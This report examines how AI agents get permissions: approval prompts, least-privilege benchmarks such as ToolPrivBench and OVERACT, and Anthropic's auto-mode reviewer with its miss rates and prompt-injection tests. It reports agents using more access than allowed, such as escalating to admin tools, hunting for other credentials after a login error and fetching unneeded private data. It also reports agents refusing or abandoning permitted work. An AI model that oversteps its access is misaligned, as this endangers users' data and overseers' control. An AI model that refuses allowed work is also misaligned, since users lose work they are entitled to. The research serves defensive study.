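OpenAI doesn't list an option to allow an action for the rest of a session. That option would suit the traveller, who may want her agent to make several calls to the airline today and none next month. One ChatGPT user asked for something similar in *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum. They wanted to approve routine updates to a project list for 30 minutes at a time.

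Browser permissions can be just as coarse. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes a choice between allowing one action and always allowing actions on a site. On an airline's site, always allowing actions could let the agent cancel the traveller's other bookings as well as search for fares.

ChatGPT's settings control when it asks for approval, but OpenAI notes that changing them doesn't revoke access the user has already granted at the other service. A user who chooses "Always ask" may still have given ChatGPT a token for her whole mailbox, so she relies on OpenAI's software to ask before using it. With MCP's progressive scopes, the mail service itself would refuse the call until she agreed. Model Context Protocol (2026) also recommends that a person always be able to refuse an individual tool call, which helps when a token allows more than the task needs.

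### Permission requests on phones

Early Android phones showed a list of an app's permissions before installation, and the user had to accept all of them or do without the app. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues tested whether this worked. They surveyed 308 Android users online and watched another 25 install apps in a laboratory. About 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation, and only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

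From 2015, Android asked for sensitive permissions while the app was running instead of at installation. iPhones already did this for some data. A request for the camera makes more sense when the user has just tried to take a photo. Wu and colleagues argue that neither method transfers well to agents. Asking at installation works only if someone knows in advance what the program will need. Asking during use suits phone apps because they need only a handful of resources, but an agent may need many pieces of data for one task.

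In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Franziska Roesner, Tadayoshi Kohno and colleagues proposed a way to grant access without a permission prompt. The operating system would treat the user's actions as permission. If she drags a file into an email program, the program gets that file and no others. If she presses a camera button, the program can use the camera. The operating system draws and protects the button, so the program can't fake the press or disguise what the button does.

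The traveller could limit her agent in the same way by attaching one document instead of connecting her whole file store. But this only works while she is present and knows which document the task needs, so it can't help when she has asked the agent to find the right file.

A single action can also grant more access than the user intends. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product OpenAI has since withdrawn, describes how users could take over the agent's browser to type a password. The agent took no screenshots while they typed, so it didn't see the password. But the browser stayed logged in afterwards, so the agent had access to the account until the user signed out.

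### Does a 93% approval rate show carelessness?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic doesn't say how many users or what period this covers. People often cite the 93% figure as evidence that users approve requests without reading them.

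A 93% approval rate alone doesn't prove that users approve requests carelessly, because most of the requests may have been proper. Suppose that 70 of 1,000 requests are for something the user shouldn't allow. A careful user refuses exactly those 70 and approves 93%. A careless user who refuses 70 at random has the same approval rate but catches only about five of the bad requests and approves the other 65.

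In general, if b is the share of requests that are improper, g the share of proper requests that users approve, and h the share of improper ones that they approve, then:

approval rate = (1 − b) × g + b × h

Careless users refuse a smaller share of bad requests, which lowers h. We can't calculate h from the approval rate without knowing more about the requests. The ChatGPT user who wanted 30-minute approvals accepted every update to the project list, and may have been right each time. To measure h, we have to show people requests that are known to be bad and count how many they refuse.

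Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later test of this kind, which Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, so h was about 86%.

Users refused about 17% of prompts early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue would produce this drop, but some of it could arise because people who click through quickly may see more prompts and so make up more of the later group.

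The study is much better evidence of carelessness than the 93% figure, but it has limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful or more inclined to trust the setup. Anthropic also published the result in support of replacing most prompts with an automatic reviewer.

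Anthropic's data from real use supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, so they do refuse some requests. However, a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, which is rarely a reason to refuse a routine command.

Users also turn single approvals into standing ones. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Some of these rules cover every command, and others cover any Python program, which can do almost anything the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts turned off.

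Defenders of asking can reply that Claude Code asked too often. Anthropic says developers faced dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, while Progent needed approval for only 6% of its rule changes. Asking less often would probably help, but not enough by itself, because more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

### Requests that look harmless one at a time

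A user who reads every request carefully can still approve a dangerous combination. Suppose the traveller's agent asks to read her email, then to open a page of hotel reviews, then to send a message to a hotel. Each request is reasonable, but together they give the agent private data, text written by strangers and a way to send information out. An attacker who plants an instruction in a review needs only these three things to steal her data. Parkinson and colleagues point out that this danger comes from the agent's combined access rather than from any one call, and they object that approval systems rarely take account of what the agent already has or how often it has asked.

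They propose giving the agent a budget for extra access, within a limit that its owner sets in advance. More powerful permissions cost more. In their example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The price also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. If φ is the share of the combination that the session already includes, the multiplier is:

1 / (1 − φ)

With one of the three elements above, the price is 1.5 times the base, and with two it is 3 times. The system always refuses the third. An element still counts after its permission expires, because the agent may remember what it read. The agent can see these prices and choose a lower-priced way to do the task. When the budget runs out, the owner gets one combined request instead of a series. Parkinson and colleagues have not tested how well this works.

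When a task has no single smallest scope, a request for one scope may also hide a choice. To list a user's Google Analytics accounts, an agent could use a read-only scope that covers 73 operations across three services, or an editing scope that covers 148 operations across two. The read-only scope can't change anything, but it reaches an extra service. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* recommends showing such alternatives to whoever approves the grant, though this gives that person more to read.

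### Predicting the user's answer

Wu, Roesner, Kohno and colleagues want software to learn a user's preferences and answer most permission requests on the user's behalf. They first studied how people make these decisions by asking 205 people in the US, recruited through the paid research site Prolific, to imagine training a personal assistant. The scenarios covered eight areas of life, including travel, health and finance.

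Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data. For each piece of data, they could choose to share it always, share it this time, withhold it this time or never share it. In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need. Every question included a warning that the assistant might do this.

The participants' decisions depended heavily on whether they understood the task. They refused to share unnecessary data 62.5% of the time when they recognised that it was unnecessary, but shared it about 78% of the time when they wrongly thought the task needed it. Nobody made the appropriate choice for every piece of data, and participants shared too much more often than too little.

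Participants were more careful with sensitive data. In the travel scenarios, they gave permanent permission for 44% of requests involving the calendar, but only 18% of those involving cloud storage, which held documents such as passport scans. This caution would sometimes have stopped the task, because they withheld passport information in 54% of cases where it was needed.

The researchers then built a model to predict the answers. It used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which read a participant's earlier decisions, basic personal details and attitudes to privacy and AI. It also used a method similar to those that recommend films, which looked for people who had made similar choices. In each round of testing, they held back a fifth of the questions and compared the model's predictions with the real answers.

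The model was right about 85.1% of 7,563 decisions. Participants had agreed to share in 69% of these and refused in 31%. Combining those shares with the paper's error rates gives the following results per 100 decisions:

| Method | Correct | Wrongful grants | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant every request | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| Model without the user's history | 67 | 9 | 24 |
| Model with history from 1 to 4 earlier tasks | 78 | 8 | 14 |
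| Model with full history | 85 | 5 | 10 |

With full history, the model would therefore share data against the user's wishes about five times in 100, and withhold data she would have shared about ten times in 100. Withholding data by mistake may lead to an extra question for her or a failed task, but sharing it by mistake could send her passport number to a company that keeps it.

Accuracy alone does not show how many refusals a model would override. Without any history, the model was 66.9% accurate, slightly worse than granting every request. But it would override only nine of the 31 refusals, while granting every request would override them all.

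When the model answered only the requests it was confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those requests made up just 25.9% of the total. Out of 100 requests, it would decide 26 and get one or two wrong, and the user would still have to answer the other 74.

These results probably overstate how well the model would do in practice. The researchers tested it only on decisions where participants had chosen "always" or "never". Those choices made up fewer than half of the answers about data that the tasks needed. In the rest, participants had asked the assistant to check with them next time, so a model that answered for them would go against their instructions. The participants were also responding to imaginary scenarios and had no real data at risk.

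Accuracy also varied between people, averaging 97.6% for the fifth of users whose answers were easiest to predict and 69.7% for the hardest fifth. It was 49% for one person, who shared freely in some areas and refused in others.

The researchers counted a prediction as correct if it matched the participant's answer, whether or not the task needed the data. If a user tends to share too much, a model that predicted her answers perfectly would share too much for her, and she would no longer see the request that might have made her reconsider.

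## The case for broad access with a restrained, monitored agent

Fixed roles, task-scoped permissions and approval requests all limit the access an agent holds. Developers could instead give a capable agent wide access and limit how it uses that access. They would train the agent to use only the access each task needs, and software would check its actions as it works.

### Work that nobody can list in advance

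Suppose a storm cancels the traveller's flight to Denver and she tells her agent to sort out the trip. It may have to rebook with another airline, move her hotel and rental car bookings, check her calendar and tell a colleague that she will be late. The access it needs depends on what it finds along the way. Permissions set in advance would either stop the agent halfway or cover almost everything, and she may be asleep when it asks for more.

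A trusted human assistant can do this job because she already has the accounts and uses only the ones she needs. Her employer accepts a grant that allows a large set of operations, A(F), and trusts her to keep the operations she uses, U, close to those the task needs, T. If an employer could trust an agent in the same way, the agent would leave most of its excess access unused.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* similarly argues that frequent approval requests prevent users of coding agents from starting a large task and walking away. Developers can instead confine an agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do, but Anthropic says someone must then configure each new capability. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a user named Kai describes an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. "Only auto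 mode enables this kind of workload," he says, referring to the setting in which software reviews the agent's actions.

Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. This may be partly because more productive developers chose to use it.

Zhao and Lin (2026) make the same case for office work in *DEPUTYBENCH*. They argue that an agent is useful only if it has broad access to a company's data and can act on it.

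Neither Anthropic nor Zhao and Lin would rely on the agent's restraint alone. Zhao and Lin treat its judgement as one layer of defence alongside technical controls, and Anthropic tells people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Their case depends on how often agents avoid using access they don't need, and on how often software catches them when they do use it.

### Choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs

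In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested the first point with a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 scenarios gives an agent a task and six simulated tools, three with ordinary permissions and three with more. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in company records. An ordinary tool makes the change through the personnel system, with its usual checks and notifications. One of the more powerful tools writes directly to the database and skips the checks.

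Any of the six tools can complete the task alone, so the agent doesn't need a powerful one. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this for each scenario. The agent gets five turns, and the ordinary tools at first return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a failed connection. Yang and colleagues count a run as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one.

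Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but under 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Models were most likely to overreach when the powerful tools offered administrator rights or a way around safety checks. Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger open model, overreached in 42.4% and 45.7% of those scenarios, respectively, but in only 13.1% of scenarios where the powerful tools affected more people or systems than necessary.

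Most of GPT-5.2's overreach came after an ordinary tool had failed. It chose a powerful tool first in five scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. These 53 cases make up its overall rate of 9.7%. Among the runs that remained at each stage, the risk rose from 0.9% at the first choice to 2.4% after one ordinary tool and at least 6.7% after two.

Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated errors make a model less confident that ordinary tools will work. But a failed connection isn't evidence that a task needs administrator rights. Anthropic describes a similar internal case outside simulations, in which an agent got a login error partway through a task and started searching for other credentials instead of asking for permission.

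Companies have since released newer models, but the main follow-up doesn't cover them. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 scenarios in October 2026 on eight models, none newer than GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The rerun shows that the original measure misses a lot of unnecessary escalation, because it doesn't count runs in which the agent tries each of the three ordinary tools once and then uses a powerful one. Every ordinary tool in the benchmark works on the second try, so the agent could have avoided the powerful tool by retrying. The table shows results for six of the models, run without special instructions.

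| Model | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished the task | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 87.7% | 99.4% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 62.9% | 66.7% | 3.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 92.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 66.9% | 50.9% |
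| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 19.9% | 11.9% |

Kimi K2.5 looks fairly restrained on the original measure, but it used a powerful tool in 87.3% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used one, but it finished only a fifth of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. This is safe, but a good human assistant would probably have tried again before giving up.

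### Training and instructing agents to use less

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to solve this problem. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after such training. Both became much better at refusing harmful requests, but the rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% for Ministral-8B and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. This makes sense, because a request to update an employee's manager isn't harmful, and the model has to learn which tool to use for it, which refusal training doesn't cover.

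Instructions help more. Yang and colleagues told agents to use the minimum necessary permissions and, after a failure, to retry or try other tools at the same level first. This reduced over-privileged choices, but the benefit shrank once tools began to fail. When Parkinson and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-397B the same instruction, it escalated before trying every ordinary tool in 9.9% of runs, down from 38.4%. The model still used a powerful tool at some point in 53.5% of scenarios, down from 77.2%.

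Parkinson and colleagues also labelled each tool with its privilege level, such as "administer, cost 9/10". For most models, the labels alone mainly delayed escalation. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels or the instruction, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels alone, it tried all three ordinary tools before using the same powerful tool. With both labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked.

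Across all scenarios, the combination raised the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-397B finished without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. Labels that gave response times in the same format didn't reduce early escalation on any model, so the improvement came from the information about privilege. The change takes little effort, but the model still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios.

Yang and colleagues got a larger improvement on small models by training them specifically to prefer less privilege. They showed each model worked examples that compared the tools' permissions and treated temporary errors as temporary. The model then practised on new tasks, where it scored highest for finishing with ordinary tools and lowest for using a powerful tool without trying an ordinary one first. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, while its general knowledge and mathematics scores changed by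 less than one percentage point. A version of the smaller Qwen3-4B that reasons before acting reached 18.9%.

In August 2026, *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* reported training the small model Qwen3.5-4B on 1,500 tasks with working commands and services. Training lowered the agent's reward when it tried to use more authority than the task needed. On 500 new tasks, the share of runs that finished correctly without excess authority rose from 64.4% to 98.5%, and the share with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. However, this kind of training may not carry over to unfamiliar situations.

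On ToolPrivBench, however, the same training barely changed the rate, which was 45.2% before and 45.0% after. The researchers then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench, and the rate fell to 38.1%. Adding a least-privilege instruction lowered it to 26.7%. These results come from the best of three training runs, which scored 97.6% on a smaller test, while the other two scored about 86%. The researchers recommend this training in addition to permission checks and sandboxes.

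### Taking more than the request calls for

An agent can also overreach when no tool has failed. *OVERACT* (2026), by Zhang, Wan and colleagues, gives the example of a banking agent that is asked for a user's balance and also fetches her transactions, savings and card details. The researchers tested seven models on 720 requests in eight areas, including banking and healthcare. All seven fetched more private data than the requests called for, making about 0.7 unnecessary calls per request on average.

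The wording of the request mattered most. The models made almost no unnecessary calls when the request was precise, but called about 2.7 times as many tools as needed when it was vague.

Zhang and colleagues explain this with a simple model of the decision. Let θ be the probability that the task needs a tool, c⁻ the cost of leaving out a needed tool and c⁺ the cost of calling an unneeded one. Calling the tool has an expected cost of (1 − θ) × c⁺, and leaving it out has an expected cost of θ × c⁻. Calling it is therefore the better choice when:

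θ > c⁺ / (c⁺ + c⁻)

If a model acts as though missing data were nine times as bad as extra data, it will fetch the user's card details whenever there seems to be more than a 10% chance that she needs them. A vague request pushes more tools over that threshold because more of them might be relevant. Zhang and colleagues offer this as an interpretation of the results, and haven't shown that models calculate this way internally.

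The researchers also tested what agents do with spare permissions. When the instructions listed exactly the tools a request needed, nearly all the excess calls disappeared. When they added unneeded tools to the list, the models made extra calls roughly in proportion to the number added. This is strong evidence against comparing these models to a trusted assistant who leaves spare access alone.

Users may welcome some of these extra calls. People who reviewed 340 of them judged 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted. When the request was vague, they judged 15.6% wanted, probably because the agent had anticipated the user's next question.

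Agents can prevent some unnecessary access themselves. Zhang and colleagues had models justify each planned tool call from the user's words, then drop any they couldn't justify. For imprecise requests, this cut a measure of unnecessary access to personal data by 43%, but the agents also called fewer of the tools they needed (89%, down from 94%). Asking for justifications without dropping any calls increased the measure of unnecessary access by about 9%.

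*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with agents' add-on skills. The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on email, shopping and file management. When the models had to choose the least privileged skill that could handle a request, they failed 35.5% to 52.7% of the time. When they were given the right skill, with its limits written out, and had to choose tools, they failed 45.2% to 66.6% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that models treat written limits as advice.

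Larger models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.4 failed the tool test more often than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, although Claude Opus 4.7 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Failures were most common when a broader tool was more convenient or a request came close to the limit of the skill.

However, the tool test counts any tool outside the reference answer as over-privileged, even one with few permissions. It also counts empty or unreadable answers as failures, and these made up 14.6% of GPT-5.5's results. The failure rates therefore overstate how often models chose a dangerous tool.

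### Working out whether a request is allowed

An agent that works for a whole company has to consider who is asking as well as what the task needs. Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SUDOBENCH*, tested this with 135 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a user asks the agent to read a memo and carry out its action items, which include emailing a client's contact list to a colleague. The memo is from a verified colleague in one version and an unverified outsider in the other. The model passes only if it sends the list in the first version and refuses in the second.

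Siu and colleagues examined four related open-source systems for running agents and found that none gives the model a list of what the user may do. Under those conditions, the two versions in each pair look identical to the model, and ten models passed an average of 5.8% of pairs. When the researchers added the author's identity and a list of the user's permissions, the average rose to 49%.

The researchers calculated that software blocking every unauthorised call would raise the models' score only to 63%. The models would still fail 37% of the requests they should carry out, and no outside check can make an agent complete a task it has refused. In 22% of the failures the researchers examined, the model refused because the data was sensitive, without citing any missing permission. An agent can therefore be too cautious even when its permissions are correct.

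Zhao and Lin tested newer models on a related problem, where the agent has to look up for itself whether a request is allowed. For example, an employee asks an agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. Company policy lets the agent open the recipient's bank record only after someone has verified the recipient. The agent can technically open the record at any time, so it has to check for that verification first.

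Each of the 100 main tasks again has an allowed version and a forbidden one. GPT-6.2 Astra handled both versions correctly in 59.8% of tasks, Gemini 4 Neon in 59.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 27.3%. Astra and Neon tended to fail in different ways. Neon never took a forbidden action such as making a payment, but it read protected records too early in 34.3% of the forbidden versions. Astra seldom read records too early, but it refused or put off 31.8% of legitimate requests.

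Across all 11 model configurations, 78.3% of violations in the forbidden versions occurred because the agent read protected information before checking whether it was allowed. A reviewer who looked only at whether the agent paid the invoice would miss these violations, because an agent can open the bank record and then correctly refuse to pay.

These scores understate how well the models would do on typical work, because Zhao and Lin chose and revised the tasks partly in response to how models performed. They also wrote 24 tasks that they did not change after testing began. On those, Astra scored 93.1%, Opus 5.5 83.3% and Neon 79.2%.

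Half of the 24 tasks involved protected information. On these, a short checklist of what to confirm raised all four tested models' scores to between 97% and 100%, even though it didn't reveal whether the request was allowed. The models could therefore follow the rules once they knew which checks to make. But someone has to write the checklist, and for open-ended work this poses the same difficulty as writing a list of permissions.

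### Automatic review of each action

Anthropic built auto mode after finding that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests. In this mode, a second language model reviews the agent's riskier actions before they run, while low-risk actions skip this review. Anthropic says the reviewer compares each action with the user's request and with rules against things like destroying data, sending it outside the company or weakening security. A separate scanner checks incoming content for prompt injections and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

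The reviewer doesn't see the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for an action. If the reviewer blocks something, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it has to stop and involve the user.

The agent holds a broad credential, and a reviewer tries to let it use only the part the user has authorised. This is similar to computing task-scoped permissions one action at a time. In one case Anthropic reports, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the account, and the reviewer caught the mismatch.

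In results published in March 2026, the reviewer missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. In the same tests, it missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

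The share of tasks in which an unauthorised action gets through is the agent's attempt rate multiplied by the reviewer's miss rate. If an agent attempts something unauthorised in 100 of 10,000 tasks and the reviewer misses 17% of those attempts, 17 get through. Halving the attempt rate through better training would reduce that to 8.5 on average, as would halving the reviewer's miss rate. The damage those attempts do still depends on what the agent can access.

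In a later Anthropic study, paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the reviewer blocked 89%. The reviewer's performance didn't decline in longer sessions. Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to design attacks on the reviewer. After Anthropic made improvements based on some of those attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Evidence from real use also supports this approach. In Anthropic's analysis of sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

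Anthropic made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans.

The most encouraging evidence of the agents' own restraint comes from a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. With auto mode on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Even with permission checks turned off, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the models resisted nearly all of these attacks without auto mode's reviewer. The testers developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks designed for the newer models might work better.

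Other tests have been less favourable. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning* cites an earlier outside stress test of auto mode that found a miss rate as high as 81%. Reported miss rates range from 5.7% to 81%, so a company can't assume any one of them will apply to its own agents.

Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off permission checks altogether, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully.

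## Can the smallest sufficient permission be known before the task starts?

Fixing an agent's limits in advance, through a role or a policy written from the request, requires knowing what the task will need. In the notation used earlier, someone has to work out T, the operations the task needs, and then find a grant F whose permitted operations, A(F), cover T with as little excess as possible. People who prefer to ask the user or monitor the agent doubt that anyone can know T in advance, so they leave part of the decision until the work is under way.

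No method can find the smallest sufficient permission set before the task starts in every case. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, by Xin Xu of Carnegie Mellon University, cites a 2003 argument by Schneider that the smallest set isn't computable in general. An approximate answer may still be good enough, depending on how often it is wrong and how serious the errors are.

### Predicting what a task needs

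Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, had models write the permissions themselves. Their benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 realistic command-line tasks. (Sharma and colleagues gave the same name to their unrelated test of PAuth.) A model receives the instruction and the environment, then lists which files the agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task, and software tests whether the task can succeed under the model's list and whether an attack can succeed.

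Leading models often left out permissions the task needed while also granting unused or sensitive ones. A developer can correct a model that is only too cautious or only too generous by pushing its answers the other way, but this doesn't work for a model that makes both errors in the same list.

Suppose a user asks an agent to shrink the photos in one folder. She names the folder, but the agent also has to run an image program, which reads its own settings file and writes to a temporary folder. A model choosing permissions in advance could leave out the temporary folder and still grant access to her whole home directory, including the file where she keeps her passwords.

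Giving the models more time to reason didn't solve the problem. Each model became more consistent in how it failed, granting either broad access that exposed sensitive files or access too narrow to complete the task.

Yan and colleagues think models struggle because they have to find every necessary permission and reject every unnecessary one in a single answer. In their method, the model first simulates the task step by step and lists every permission it might need, then checks whether the task justifies each one and how sensitive it is. This reduced successful attacks for every model tested. It also raised success on sensitive tasks for models whose permissions had been too tight, by 15.8% in the best case.

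### What each error costs

An unneeded permission gives a hijacked agent more to misuse, while a missing one stops the task or requires asking the user but doesn't directly help an attacker. In Noyan's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld needed permissions less often than the small trained model. But with both models at their standard settings, Haiku granted at least one unneeded permission in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model.

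Both models give each permission a confidence score, and the company sets the minimum score a permission needs before the agent receives it. The table shows the results at the different minimums Noyan tried, with unneeded permissions measured in the same risk points as before.

| Threshold | Small model: tasks with every needed permission | Small model: excess risk points per task | Haiku 4.5: tasks with every needed permission | Haiku 4.5: excess risk points per task |
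|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every permission | 73% | 0.42 | 78% | 0.67 |
| 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4, depending on risk | 79% | 0.53 | 86% | 0.91 |
| 0.5, 0.3 or 0.1, depending on risk | 84% | 0.97 | 90% | 2.88 |

For Haiku, moving from the middle row to the last lets four more tasks in 100 go through but more than triples the excess risk. Neither model granted every needed permission in more than 90% of tasks at any setting.

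A threshold also implies a judgement about how bad an unneeded permission is compared with a missing one. The rule that Zhang and colleagues used to explain unnecessary tool calls applies here. If the confidence scores are accurate probabilities, a threshold of 0.8 makes sense when an unneeded permission is four times as bad as a missing one, and a threshold of 0.4 makes sense when it is two-thirds as bad. Someone has to choose that ratio, and a bank would probably choose differently from a design studio.

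Unneeded grants and missing permissions also call for different fixes. Three of the 15 permissions, for reading databases, email and an internal wiki, accounted for 58% of the small model's unneeded grants, so a company could write special rules for those three. The missing permissions were spread almost evenly over 12 of the 15. When Noyan used a fixed list of approved cases instead of the model to decide on outside email, the share of tasks missing a permission fell only from 21% to 18%.

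Parkinson and colleagues warn that when narrow limits interrupt an agent's work, users are likely to approve a broad increase in its permissions just to make progress. A company that predicts more narrowly what a task will need, in order to keep attackers out, might therefore end up with agents that hold more permissions than before.

### Where prediction works better

Predictions look more reliable when the work is all of one kind. CapScope, the system in *Authority Is Not a String*, sets an agent's limits before the agent reads any code. A model predicts which files and commands a repair will need from the developer's request and the project's file names. In tests on five Python repair tasks, with nobody available to approve more access, agents completed 68 of 75 repairs under these limits, compared with between 68 and 72 under three looser arrangements.

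So the forecasts were nearly always sufficient, but the completion rate doesn't measure whether they were broader than necessary. A forecast could allow changes anywhere in the source folder when the repair affects only one file. File names are also unusually good clues to which permissions a task needs. A request to fix the login tests points to files with "login" or "test" in their names, while a request to sort out a trip doesn't point to anything so specific.

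Waiting to set permissions until the agent has a plan may also help. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a model trained to set permissions for the helper agents it directs. In one case, the main agent had to decide whether satellite images and legal documents justified a reported boundary change. It gave the images to one helper, the survey measurements to a second and the legal definition of the boundary to a third. It limited each helper to the tools and files for its own part, and the team still finished the task. The main agent had already divided up the work when it set these limits, so it had more information than the original request provided. This is a single case chosen to illustrate the method, so it can't show how often helpers would lack access they needed.

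A predictor can't look up everything it needs. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) distinguishes information about the object an action would affect from conditions on what the agent may do to it. Software can find out which files a command would delete, but the user decides whether they should be deleted. If she hasn't said, more information about the files may not help. The paper cites earlier work in which giving checking software more information didn't always make it more accurate.

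### When several grants are equally small

Developers can sometimes find out afterwards whether a task needed a permission. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the rule files that tell coding agents how a project works, because an attacker can alter such a file to request excessive permissions. It removes one requested permission and runs the task again. If the results pass the project's tests both with and without the permission, the task didn't need it.

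This is a practical definition of need, but removing permissions one at a time can give a misleading answer. Suppose a grant includes two scopes and either one is enough. The task still works when the developer removes either scope alone, so the test marks both as unnecessary. If the developer removes both, the task fails. The agent needs one of them, but the test doesn't show which to keep.

Xu measured how often this kind of choice arises in the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. Google's tables list 23,852 methods, the operations a program can request, and the scopes that allow each one. If a method lists several scopes, any one of them is enough. Microsoft's tables do the same for Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach Microsoft 365 email, files and Teams messages.

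Xu calls one grant smaller than another only if it allows some of the same operations and nothing else. A grant F is minimal for a task if it is sufficient and no other sufficient grant is smaller. In symbols, there is no grant G with:

T ⊆ A(G) ⊊ A(F)

A task can have several minimal grants, each allowing something the others don't. To measure how often this happens, Xu built tasks from the tables' groupings, such as all the methods for one type of resource, and used software to find every minimal grant for each task. Xu split the Microsoft Graph tasks into three groups by account type and whether the program acts for a user. In the two larger groups, with more than 400 tasks each, 29.8% and 30.7% of tasks had more than one minimal grant. In the third, which had only 24 tasks, 33.3% did. For Google, 90 of 2,822 tasks (3.2%) had more than one. Xu attributes the difference to Google's more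 finely divided scopes.

One of the Google tasks is to read basic information about projects in BigQuery, a service for storing and analysing large amounts of data. Two grants are minimal:

| Scope | Methods allowed | Services reached | Methods that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| bigquery | 286 | 10 | 144 |
| cloud-platform.read-only | 565 | 27 | 61 |

The first scope covers about half as many methods as the second but lets the agent alter and delete data. The second is Google's read-only scope, although Xu classifies 61 of its methods as making changes. Xu bases this mostly on the type of web request each method uses, so some of the 61 may be harmless.

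Which grant is smaller depends on how much worse it is to change data than to read it. Let each reading method count as 1 and each changing method as w. The scores are then:

bigquery: 142 + 144w

cloud-platform.read-only: 504 + 61w

The two scopes score the same when w, the weight given to a change, is about 4.4. If w is 3, the weight that Parkinson and colleagues suggest for writing, the bigquery scope is smaller, scoring 574 against 687 for the read-only scope. If w is 9, the read-only scope is smaller, scoring 1,053 against 1,438. A company might prefer the bigquery scope if it is worried about leaks, and the read-only scope if it is worried about losing its data.

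The company could face this choice even if it knew T exactly before the task started, and watching the agent work wouldn't settle it. The company can decide in advance which risk matters more and set its software to break ties that way, as MiniScope does by scoring how sensitive each scope is.

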